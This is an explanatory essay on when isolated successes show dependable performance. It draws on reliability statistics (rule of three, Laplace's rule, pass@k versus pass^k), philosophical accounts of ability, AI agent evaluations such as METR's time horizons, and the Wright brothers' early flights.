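# From "it can work" to "it works reliably": when an occasional success is evidence of dependable performance

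## What is being claimed when someone says a thing can work

A system has a capability if it has done a task at least sometimes, whatever its success rate. Its reliability is the probability that it performs as required over a stated number of attempts or length of time, in the conditions where people depend on it. A surgical technique, a prototype aircraft or a computer program may succeed on the first try and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of computer systems whose failure has serious consequences, adopts Jean-Claude Laprie's definition of a dependable system as one on which reliance "may justifiably be placed". Reliance is justified only when people have grounds for it, and a system may be reliable long before they do. This report examines how far an observed success supplies those grounds.

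In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. The estimate for Mythos Preview was about sixteen hours, the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and alarmed posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a graph with a 50% threshold "does not address reliable performance".

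Both sides are right on most points. Marcus did not deny that the model had done the tasks; he called it "awfully good at coding" compared with its predecessors. METR does not claim that the model can do sixteen-hour jobs dependably. It publishes no figure for 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It also describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work. The remaining dispute is about extrapolating to higher success rates. METR expects horizons at those rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% do, while Marcus points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. As of May 2026, he was right about the missing data, but a lack of data is not evidence that the trend breaks.

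### Four claims

"It can work" may mean any of four things. The weakest is the possibility claim that nothing known prevents the system from doing the task. An argument from physics, the example of a similar system, or the lack of any known obstacle can support this claim.

A demonstration is at least one observed success under stated conditions. It requires someone to build the system and run it, and it requires a checker, which is a person, program or procedure that tells a correct result from a wrong one. The checker can be the hard part. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking under the hotel's rules, and inspected the company records afterwards. Many failed attempts had ended cleanly after valid-looking actions, so an observer who read only the agent's last message would have counted some of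 them as successes.

A success rate is the probability that an attempt at a given kind of task succeeds under given conditions. One demonstration provides very little evidence about it. Estimating the rate requires making repeated attempts, each from the same starting point, and counting the failures as well as the successes.

A claim that something is reliable in use also requires trials whose conditions match those of use closely enough for the results to carry over. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why this holds even for a computer program, which may seem either to work or not. A program that fails on a particular input will generally fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. But it is uncertain when such an input will next arrive, and that depends on the users, so the same operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome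 at another. Littlewood concludes that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that results from one environment do not predict reliability in a different one.

In 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In a passage quoted in *8th July 2026* (Willison, 2026), Sumner recalls that at first he "didn't expect it to work". After a few days, a high percentage of Bun's existing tests began to pass, and he decided to adopt the new version. In July, Willison found signs of the translated program inside Anthropic's coding tool, which meant it was apparently in use on millions of devices. That use provides a lot of evidence about the translated program but only one success for the translation method, achieved with a human expert watching and correcting the process for most of eleven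 days. One success doesn't show how often translations of that size would succeed. To estimate that rate, one would first have to define what counts as an attempt.

### What a run of successes supports

One success in one trial disproves "impossible", though philosophers dispute whether a lucky success even shows an ability. A single success puts only a weak lower limit on the success rate. That limit is usually expressed as a 95% lower bound: the lowest rate at which a result this good would still occur 5% of the time. For one success in one trial, the bound is 5%, because a system that works one time in twenty has a 5% chance of succeeding in a single trial.

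That figure assumes there were no other attempts. Suppose a team tried ten times and showed only the one that worked. A system with a success rate of about 0.5% has a 5% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the lower bound falls to about 0.5%. With a hundred attempts, it falls to about 0.05%. A viewer who does not know the number of attempts cannot calculate a bound.

Failures can also be missing from a report because nobody looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical trials, discusses this under the heading "zero events". When investigators report that a drug caused no serious harm, the guide recommends asking how thoroughly they searched, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

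The rule of three is the most common formula when the count is complete and honest. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. If each operation carries a risk $r$ of some event, and the operations are independent, the chance that $n$ of them pass without the event is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $r$ gives the highest risk still compatible with the clean record, and for $n$ above about 30 the answer is close to $3/n$. None of the published series that Eypasch examined reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

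A small series has a high upper bound because it contains little information, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk, and the operation may be perfectly safe. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the numerator from 3 to about 4.6. Littlewood therefore gives a figure of about 4,600 failure-free demands before one can be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. For aircraft flight control, the target is one failure in a billion hours, and by the same calculation, demonstrating it would take more testing than anyone can do.

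Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the probability that the next attempt will succeed. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that before the first trial every success rate from zero to one is equally probable. After $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability of success on the next is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$. One success gives two thirds, which sounds far more encouraging than a lower bound of 5% from the same evidence because it is an average over all the success rates the system might have, while the 5% is a pessimistic limit.

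| Successes in a row, no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate | Laplace's probability that the next attempt succeeds | Laplace's probability that as many again all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 61% | 88% | 54% |
| 30 | 90% | 97% | 51% |
| 100 | 97% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 50% |

The last column comes from applying the rule repeatedly, and it settles near one half as the record grows. Littlewood cites the equivalent result for running time: a system that has run for some number of hours without failure has about an even chance of running that long again without failure. A long record without failures therefore supports confidence only over a much shorter period. The row for six successes is relevant to METR's chart because METR runs each task six times. If a model passes a task all six times, those runs alone don't rule out a failure rate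 above one third.

When the data are few, Laplace's estimate depends heavily on his starting assumption. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different starting assumptions, each meant to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failure has occurred. After 100 clean trials, the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's, gives an expected failure rate of about 0.5%, while Laplace's gives about 1%. The paper favors including what is known about the system in the calculation.

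By Laplace's rule, five thousand years of sunrises make the odds 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. But he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Knowledge of the mechanism can justify either more or less confidence than the count alone. Laplace remarks that if somebody changes the coin before every throw, past throws are no evidence about the next. Littlewood similarly considers it conservative to treat a repaired program as a new one and restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a fault.

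### Repeated attempts and long chains

Many uses of a system involve more than one attempt, and then a single success rate leads to very different results according to what the user needs. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that no attempt affects any other. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the probability that all of them succeed is $p^k$. Take $p = 0.3$ and $k = 10$. The at-least-once rate is about 97%. The every-time rate is about 0.0006%, or one chance in 170,000. Someone who can try ten times and keep the best result has a nearly certain tool; someone who needs ten correct results in a row has a useless one.

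In work on AI these quantities go by the names pass@k and pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed the second because the first was already standard for computer code. Programmers often have automatic tests that pick out the attempt that worked, so one good answer among many is worth having. An airline customer who wants to change a flight gets one attempt. To estimate the two rates, an evaluator runs a task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes, and asks what would happen on drawing $k$ of those runs at random:

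$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If three of ten runs succeed and $k = 2$, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs, which gives an every-time rate of 6.7%, and at least one succeeds in 24, which gives an at-least-once rate of 53%. Yao and colleagues calculate this for each task separately and then average over the tasks.

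The every-time formula also applies to a single job with many steps that must all succeed. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For the job to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 tries. Laplace illustrated the effect with a story that passes through twenty witnesses, each right nine times in ten, and has about a 12% chance of arriving intact. These figures assume that nothing corrects mistakes along the way. If a check catches half of the errors in time to correct them, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the hundred-step job succeeds about 61% of the time. Much of the engineering that Rushby surveys consists of such checks, which detect a damaged internal state before it affects the service.

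### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent, or nearly so. Real failures often break this assumption, usually because some tasks are harder than others. In the trials by Li and colleagues, with twenty attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of all attempts. Raising 0.665 to the twentieth power predicts that it would succeed every time on 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.7% of all attempts. The at-least-once formula predicts that it would complete practically 100% of tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but it completed 89%.

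So the pooled rate made long runs of success look far too rare and retrying look too effective. METR's results show the same pattern. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user whose tasks fall in the first third may get dependable results from a system with an average success rate of 50%, if there is some way to recognise such tasks beforehand.

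Attempts at the same task may also succeed or fail together because of a shared circumstance. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such variation alters both repeated-trial rates even when the average stays the same, and recommends inspecting the trials when the predicted and observed rates differ widely. Engineers met a more serious form of this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of a program that would then vote. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would make one excellent system, but Littlewood reports that in experiments their failures were not independent. The teams tended to make similar mistakes. Even without that tendency, an input that one version fails on is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

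An attempt can also change the conditions for the next one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Li and colleagues met this condition by restoring the company's records before every trial. Outside the test, if an agent refunds the wrong order, the money is already gone when it tries again.

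## The beginner who hits the bull's-eye: whether one success shows an ability

In the 1970s, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that doing something once does not usually show that a person is able to do it. He imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and cannot repeat the shot. Kenny himself never knew how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and got it right half the time. He also described how Pope Pius XII greeted American servicemen with a speech in English that he had learned by heart with an elocution coach. The Pope was speaking English, but Kenny denied that he was able to speak it in the normal sense. *Week 1*, a seminar handout on ability (Mandelkern 2024), quotes these passages and the one exception Kenny allowed. A single performance may be enough if the task is so difficult that nobody could do it by luck, such as pushing one's wife in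 a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

Odds explain the exception. A success is evidence of skill to the extent that skilled people succeed more often than unskilled ones. Someone who knows how to spell "seize" always gets it right and a guesser gets it right half the time, so one correct spelling only doubles the odds that the writer knows. A darts expert who hits the bull's-eye on half her throws does so 500 times as often as a beginner who hits it once in a thousand, so one hit multiplies the odds of expertise by 500. Even so, one hit may not be enough to identify an expert. If a thousand such beginners and one expert each throw once, anyone who hits the bull's-eye is still twice as likely to be a beginner as to be the expert.

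### Two principles about possibility

Kenny's target was a theory of the word "can". Logicians analyse possibility in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Something is possible if it happens in at least one world of the relevant kind. Several philosophers had proposed that ability is possibility of a special kind, so that "Jones can speak German" means that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German. If they were right, Kenny reasoned, then ability should obey the laws of possibility, and he found two that it seems to break. *Abilities*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes the first of them as

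$$A \to \Diamond A,$$

where the diamond means "it is possible that". In words, whatever happens is possible. Applied to ability, the principle becomes the claim that anyone who does a thing is able to do it, and the hopeless darts player is a counterexample. The other principle is

$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \to (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B).$$

If it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible. Kenny used a pack of cards to argue that ability does not follow this rule. From a face-down pack, he could on request draw a card that was either red or black, but he could not draw a red card on request or a black card on request.

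The card example is a stronger objection to the possibility theory than the darts example. A defender of the theory can drop the principle about darts, because some standard systems of modal logic do without it, but the principle about cards holds even in the weakest standard system. If it is possible for Kenny to pick a card that is red or black, then he picks such a card in some relevant world. If that card is red, it is possible for him to pick a red card, and if it is black, it is possible for him to pick a black one. Kenny concluded that ability "is not any kind of possibility".

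The logician Mark Brown replied in 1988 that possible worlds could still be used to analyze ability if one used sets of them. Roughly, a person is able to do something if she has an option on which it happens however the rest turns out. Someone drawing from a pack is therefore able to draw a card that is red or black, but not able to draw a red one, because no way of drawing guarantees red. Likewise, no throw available to the beginner guarantees a bull's-eye, so her lucky hit does not show an ability. This captures the idea that ability requires control. Taken strictly, it also denies the ability to an expert, since her dart will miss if somebody jogs her elbow.

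### Possible in view of which facts

The possibility theory is more flexible than Kenny's argument suggests, because the relevant facts can change with the conversation. In a passage that Mandelkern also quotes, the American philosopher David Lewis observed that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he could, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it. He then warned readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, since he had never learned the language. He could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his anatomy, but not once his lack of training was also taken into account. The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed this idea into the standard account of "can". On her account, "she can do it" is true if she does it in at least one possible world that fits the facts relevant in the context.

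The account has trouble with a beginner who is about to throw. In Mandelkern's version, Susie, a haphazard player who hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws, says she can hit it. If the relevant facts are her strength, her eyesight and the distance to the board, a hit is compatible with all of them, so she is right on this account. Yet most people would hesitate to agree with her. Adding further facts until they rule out a hit would make "Susie can't hit it" true, but nobody is in a position to say that either, since she may be about to hit it.

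English speakers can partly avoid this problem because "can" is looser than "is able to". In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio points out that because beginners are sometimes lucky, it sounds fine to say that a first-time player can hit the bull's-eye on this throw, but wrong to say that she is able to. It also sounds wrong to call a lottery ticket holder either able or unable to win. Santorio's explanation is that "able" presupposes a causal link between the person and the result. An expert's intention to throw is sufficient for a hit if there is no sudden gust of wind and nobody pushes her. A beginner's intention is not sufficient even then, since chance also affects how her arm moves. Where luck could produce the result, neither "able" nor "unable" is true. The condition about circumstances also lets us call the expert with the jogged elbow able, but it raises the question of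 how much we can blame on bad circumstances before "able" loses its meaning.

### Whether she would succeed if she tried

An older theory, the conditional analysis, goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore. It holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This fits Susie's case fairly well. "If I try, I'll hit the bull's-eye" is very probably false, and people respond to her boast in much the same way.

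As a definition, however, the analysis fails in both directions. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call it "almost uncontroversially false". Some people pass its test but lack the ability. A woman in a coma cannot raise her arm, but she would raise it if she tried, because she could only try if she were out of the coma. Likewise, a man with a phobia of spiders may be unable to touch one, although he would touch it if he could bring himself to try.

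Conversely, a person can fail at something they are able to do. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of the generation before Kenny, described missing a very short putt that he could have holed. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. A good golfer does not lose the ability to sink easy putts each time she misses one. A single failure is therefore no better proof of inability than a single success is of ability.

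A defender of the conditional analysis can reply by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires everything to be in place for a serve here and now. Similarly, the golfer would have kept her general ability to sink short putts but lacked the specific ability to sink that one. Vetter and Jaster object that this makes it impossible to fail at anything one has the specific ability to do. If you reach for a coin and it slips from your fingers, the reply implies that you lacked the specific ability to pick it up.

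In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed a repair. On their analysis, a person can do something if there is some action available to her such that, if she tried to do *that*, she would do the thing in question. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, illustrates this with a lift whose wires for the second and third floors have been crossed. If Susie tries to reach the second floor, she will press the wrong button and arrive at the third. She can still get to the second floor, because she would arrive there if she tried to go to the third. The analysis also covers a man who breathes abnormally whenever he tries to breathe normally. He can breathe normally, because he would do so if he tried to play the piano instead.

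An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Mandelkern that the repair creates a new difficulty. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on an autopilot, and he doesn't know which. What is the chance that he can turn it on? One natural answer is 10%, the chance that he succeeds if he presses a button. Another is 100%, because one of the buttons works and he is free to press it. The analysis allows both answers, depending on whether the available actions are "press a button" or "press button one", "press button two" and so on. But it also allows the actions to be "press an odd button" and "press an even button", which gives 20%, and nobody understands the question that way. Mandelkern thinks that a restriction on how people group actions could solve this, though he concedes that his version is vague. The 100% answer is true but of no practical use to Jim, who needs to know his chance of success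 given what he knows.

### Whether a fluke proves an ability after all

The same paper argues against Kenny's conclusion. Mandelkern asks for the chance that Susie will be able to hit a bull's-eye at three o'clock, and the obvious answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer would have to be zero, since everyone knows that she has no control over where her darts land. To show that people aren't just reporting the chance that she *will* hit it, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she will hit it then falls to 0.05%, while the chance that she can hit it remains 0.1%. The judgment about what she can do therefore matches her chance of success if she tries.

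He treats the cards the same way. The chance that a player can draw a red card from a shuffled pack is 50%. One of the two claims, that she can draw a red card or that she can draw a black one, may well be true, but neither is probable enough to assert. If she tries for a red card and gets one, she was able to draw it. On this view, Susie was able to hit the bull's-eye on the throw that hit it. Mandelkern was arguing partly against his own earlier joint paper, which described a claim of ability as a kind of guarantee that the action is within the person's control.

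His argument rests on his own intuitions and informal polling, and people are often bad at judging probabilities. He replies that the usual errors disappear once explained, and that he knows of no explanation that would lower a careful person's estimate from 0.1% to zero. Even if he is right, the conclusion covers only the specific ability to hit the bull's-eye on that throw. He agrees with Kenny, and expects everyone else to agree, that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it. He suspects that Kenny confused the two kinds of ability, since the darts player who cannot repeat his shot lacks the general ability, while the example of the guesser who spells "seize" correctly once concerns the specific ability to spell it on that occasion.

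The disagreement therefore matters much less for prediction than it first appears. Someone deciding whether to put Susie on the team wants to know how well she will do over her next hundred throws, and philosophers on both sides would agree that one hit is not enough to tell.

### Ability as a proportion of successes

On the definition in Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020), a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. Ability then comes in degrees, and the context determines what proportion is sufficient. In the dispute over METR's chart, for example, METR used a threshold of 50%, while Marcus wanted a much higher one. Susie's success rate of one in a thousand falls short of any ordinary threshold, but the golfer's miss is compatible with having the ability because it is one failure among a great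 many successes. To deal with coma patients and phobics, Jaster also requires that there be some relevant situations in which the person intends to act.

Two difficulties remain, and the first is Kenny's pack of cards. Someone who hits the bull's-eye on half her throws is plainly able to hit it, but someone who draws a red card half the time has no ability to draw red cards. The proportions are equal, so a fixed threshold can't explain both judgments. A defender could say that the context demands a higher proportion for cards, presumably because anyone would draw a red one half the time. In that case, a success rate shows skill only when compared with the rate that luck would produce.

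The other difficulty is deciding which situations to count. A player may hit the target nine times in ten in a quiet room and three times in ten in a noisy pub. She has the ability if the relevant situations are mostly quiet rooms, but may not if they are mostly pubs. There are also infinitely many possible situations, so there is no simple way to calculate the proportion in which she succeeds, and Jaster devotes a section of her book to this problem. Evaluators face a practical version of it when they choose test cases, which is why Littlewood wanted test cases to be representative of actual use.

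### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists draw a different distinction, which Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is the knowledge that underlies what a system can do, and performance is what the system actually does when using it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday". She may also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because her working memory is limited. By contrast, an English speaker who understands nothing of a Mandarin sentence lacks the relevant knowledge.

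To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to remove the obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggested that they expected things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which strengthened the evidence that he lacked the competence.

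Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. Programs that recognise images have labelled patterns of visual noise as an armadillo and an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Such errors don't prove that the programs see nothing as people do, because the two may be working under different constraints. A program often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can answer freely, and a program may receive a uniformly sharp image, while the human eye is sharp only at the centre. Firestone recommends giving both the same constraints before drawing conclusions about what either knows. Successes need the same caution, since a machine and a person may perform equally well for different reasons.

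This helps to explain errors, but it is little comfort to anyone who depends on the system. If a translator knows both languages perfectly but makes a serious slip in every tenth contract, the client still receives those slips. Competence does matter to the client when a failure comes from a removable obstacle, such as a badly worded request or too little time. Removing the obstacle may then raise the success rate a good deal, whereas trying again under better conditions will not help if the knowledge is missing.

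People also rely on assumptions about competence when they generalise from one success to other tasks. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post on an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that he has long warned against doing this with machines. We can reasonably expect a person who does one intellectually demanding thing to be able to do many others, because long experience of people supports that expectation. It may not hold for a program that produces the same result by other means, though the program's success is still evidence about very similar tasks.

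### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the philosophers' debate to AI. In its simplest form, their proposal is that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (their quotation marks). They take no position on how far models are agents. They discuss general capabilities, as in "Jian can hit a home run", not specific ones, as in "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

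To test such a claim, an evaluator must choose a set of questions or tasks and a rule for what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with Kevin, who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. An evaluator can show him real and fake Ming vases and count his correct answers. If the test vases come from the Yuan dynasty instead, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Likewise, a test for a program that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies should contain a high proportion of such reviews.

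The evaluator must also decide what counts as the model. A language model's core is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and gives a score to each possible next fragment of a word. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a fragment, adds instructions that the user never sees, and may block some answers. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat the rest as conditions of the test, though they regard this as largely a matter of convention. The choice affects what a failure shows. If a filter blocks a correct answer, the customer gets nothing, even though the core function worked correctly. Customers who buy the whole product therefore need a success rate that includes the effects of the other software.

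Their definition is stricter than the everyday one, which counts anything a system has done at least sometimes as a "capability". A model that solves a problem on one attempt in twenty has the capability in the everyday sense but not in theirs. Two people could agree on every test result and still contradict each other about whether the model "has the capability", unless one of them states the rate.

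### When "can" carries a success rate

The past-tense sentence "Ginger was able to make the shot" usually means that she made it. Used this way, it reports one success and implies nothing about how often she succeeds. "She can hit it, beginners are sometimes lucky" claims only that a hit is possible, which is true if her success rate is above zero. If the success was genuine, no later run of failures can refute either sentence.

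"She can hit it on this throw" is closer to a prediction. According to Mandelkern, its probability normally equals her success rate when she tries, so a speaker who asserts it implies that the rate is high. The general claim "She can hit the bull's-eye" covers many throws in the conditions where she usually plays. One success is weak evidence for it, except in cases like Kenny's tightrope.

Claims about machines are mostly of this general kind, even when the evidence for them is a single event. Mandelkern imagines a lift that is supposed to be able to carry three thousand pounds, but whose cable has a 30% chance of snapping under that load. He puts the probability that the lift can carry the load at 70%, which is reasonable for one trip. But a posted maximum load applies to every trip. At that rate the chance of ten safe trips in a row is under 3%, and the owner could not defend the notice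 by saying that the lift had once carried the load.

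## The first aeroplanes: what the Wright flights and Langley's failures showed

In September 1901, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that nobody could build a machine to carry even one man through the air at will without discovering some new metal or some new force. He returned to the subject in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, two weeks after Samuel Langley's full-size aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on its first launch and eight weeks before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew. Newcomb still reprinted most of the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He has become the standard example of an expert who called flight impossible, and defenders of new technologies still cite him. But he made several claims, and aviators took about eight years to refute them.

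### Newcomb's claims

Newcomb's central argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* is geometrical. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold, because weight depends on volume, but its wing area rises only fourfold. Each square foot of wing then has to hold up twice as much weight. Newcomb saw the same rule in animals. Most fliers are small insects, and the condor, which weighs much less than a man, reportedly struggles to take off after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, made by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

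The geometry is correct, but it does not determine how large a flying machine can be. The lift of a wing increases with its area and with the square of its speed. If $L$ is the length of the machine and $v$ its speed, weight grows as $L^3$ and lift as $L^2v^2$, so lift still balances weight if $v$ grows as $\sqrt{L}$. A machine twice as long must therefore fly about 41% faster, and it needs about 41% more power per pound of weight. At some size no engine will be powerful enough, but designers can find that size only by measurement. Newcomb imagined a flat plane ten feet square carrying a man at up to a few hundred feet per second. The Wrights' first powered machine had five times as much wing area and flew at about 45 feet per second.

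He also thought that any breakdown in the air would be fatal, whereas a ship with a broken engine floats until help arrives. He could not see how a pilot who depended on speed to stay up could ever slow down enough to land. He argued from the history of invention that people almost never solve a problem that has defeated their predecessors unless somebody first discovers a new force or substance. In the later version he said it was as certain as any physical fact could be that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would make a practicable machine in which men could fly "long distances through the air".

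| Newcomb's claim | What refuted it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The first successful machine will carry nothing heavier than an insect | Orville Wright's flight of 12 seconds | 17 December 1903 |
| A machine that carries one man from place to place at will needs a new metal or force | Controlled circuits of a field, then a flight of 24 miles | 1904–1905 |
| Any breakdown in the air will be fatal | Wilbur Wright's safe landing after he ran out of fuel | 5 October 1905 |
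| Even with a new discovery, a machine will carry only its owner | The first flight with a passenger | 14 May 1908 |
| Known materials and forces will not take men long distances | Harry Atwood's flight from St. Louis to New York | 1911 |

The fourth flight of 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, less than a sixth of a mile, so it did not disprove the claim about long distances. The 24-mile flight of 1905 arguably did. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* still quoted the claim after Atwood's journey, as an example of a mistaken authority.

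### Four flights in one morning

The Wrights had made an attempt three days earlier. Wilbur took off down the slope of a sand dune, pointed the nose up too sharply, and came down after three and a half seconds. The brothers counted this as a failure because he had landed well below his starting point. By Orville's description of success, reproduced in the National Park Service handbook *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina* (1961), the machine had to carry a man, raise itself by its own power, fly forward without losing speed, and land at a point as high as the one it had left. Without the condition about height, a glide down a hill with the engine running would have counted as a success.

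On 17 December, they laid their starting track on level ground and flew into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour. Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds, Wilbur 175 feet in about 12 seconds, Orville 200 feet in 15 seconds, and Wilbur 852 feet in 59 seconds. The machine rose and dipped throughout, and the first and last flights ended when it darted into the sand. The last landing broke the frame of the front rudder. Soon afterwards a gust rolled the machine over several times, and it never flew again. Its powered flights, leaving out the failed attempt, totalled about 98 seconds.

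Four successes in five attempts give a 95% lower bound of 34% on the success rate. That bound applies only to the modest task of staying up for at least 12 seconds over soft, level sand with one of the two most practised glider pilots in the world at the controls. Nobody could have inferred from the count alone that the brothers were close to building a dependable aeroplane.

### Why the Wrights had grounds for more confidence

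After the failed attempt and before any of the successes, Wilbur wrote to his father, "There is now no question of final success." He had better reasons for confidence than his record of attempts. Yet in 1901 he had told Orville that nobody would fly for a thousand years. The brothers had just tested a glider built from the air pressure tables published under the name of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, and it had produced far less lift than they expected.

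The Wrights decided to make their own measurements, so they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and sixteen inches square with a fan that drove air through it at about 25 miles an hour. They mounted small model wings inside on balances they had designed, which showed lift and drag as angles on a protractor. In about two months, they tested more than 200 shapes at angles from 2 to 45 degrees. They found, among other things, that a long, narrow wing was more efficient than a short, broad one. They made the next glider's wingspan about six times the width of the wing, up from three.

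Good results with six-inch models might not have held for a 32-foot wing. The Wright brothers tested this in 1902 by flying their new glider themselves. In nearly 1,000 glides, it was about twice as efficient as any earlier glider.

Gliding also exposed faults in the controls when they usually led only to a short fall onto sand. To raise a wing that had dropped, the pilot twisted the wings so that the low one met the air at a steeper angle. This increased the low wing's lift but also its drag, which slowed it and sometimes made it sink further. The brothers added a fixed vertical tail to hold the glider straight. This solved the problem but created a worse one, because when the glider slid sideways, air striking the tail pushed the glider further into the turn. Orville suggested making the tail movable, and Wilbur suggested connecting it to the wires that twisted the wings, so that a single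 movement of the pilot's hips worked both.

By the end of 1902, the only major parts the Wrights still had to add were an engine and propellers. Nobody had a usable theory of aerial propellers, so the brothers worked one out. When they tested the finished propellers, the thrust was within 1% of their calculation. They had designed the machine for an 8-horsepower engine, and the engine they built gave about 12.

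These results make a 12-second flight stronger evidence than it would be on its own. If someone with no measurements had stayed up that long in a strong wind, a lucky gust could plausibly have explained it. The Wrights had measured the lift, thrust and weight, and could predict from them that the machine would fly. The flight confirmed the prediction, so it was reasonable to expect that a similar machine would also fly. As with Laplace's sunrises, knowing the mechanism justified more confidence than the number of successes alone.

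However, the brothers were confident only about what they had measured. *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina* describes the problem of controlling a flying machine as solved in 1902, which overstates their progress. On 17 December 1903, Orville found that the front rudder, which made the machine climb or dive, swung too far whenever he moved it. In 1904, the brothers made about 100 flights in a second machine, totalling 45 minutes in the air, or an average of 27 seconds per flight. They were still changing the controls in the middle of 1905, when they separated the tail from the wing-twisting wires that Wilbur had joined to it. Their tests of wings, propellers and glides were good evidence that a powered machine would get off the ground and respond to its pilot, but poor evidence about how long he could keep it under control.

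### From 59 seconds to an Army contract

On 5 October 1905, Wilbur flew a third machine in circles for about 24 miles. The Park Service handbook gives his time as 38 minutes and 3 seconds, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission as 39.5 minutes, and *#224 Wright Flyer III*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), as 39 minutes and 24 seconds. The commission says he landed only because he had run out of fuel. ASME stresses that the machine had by then repeatedly taken off, manoeuvred and landed under control. This repetition is better evidence of dependability than the record flight, because a single long flight might have depended on calm weather.

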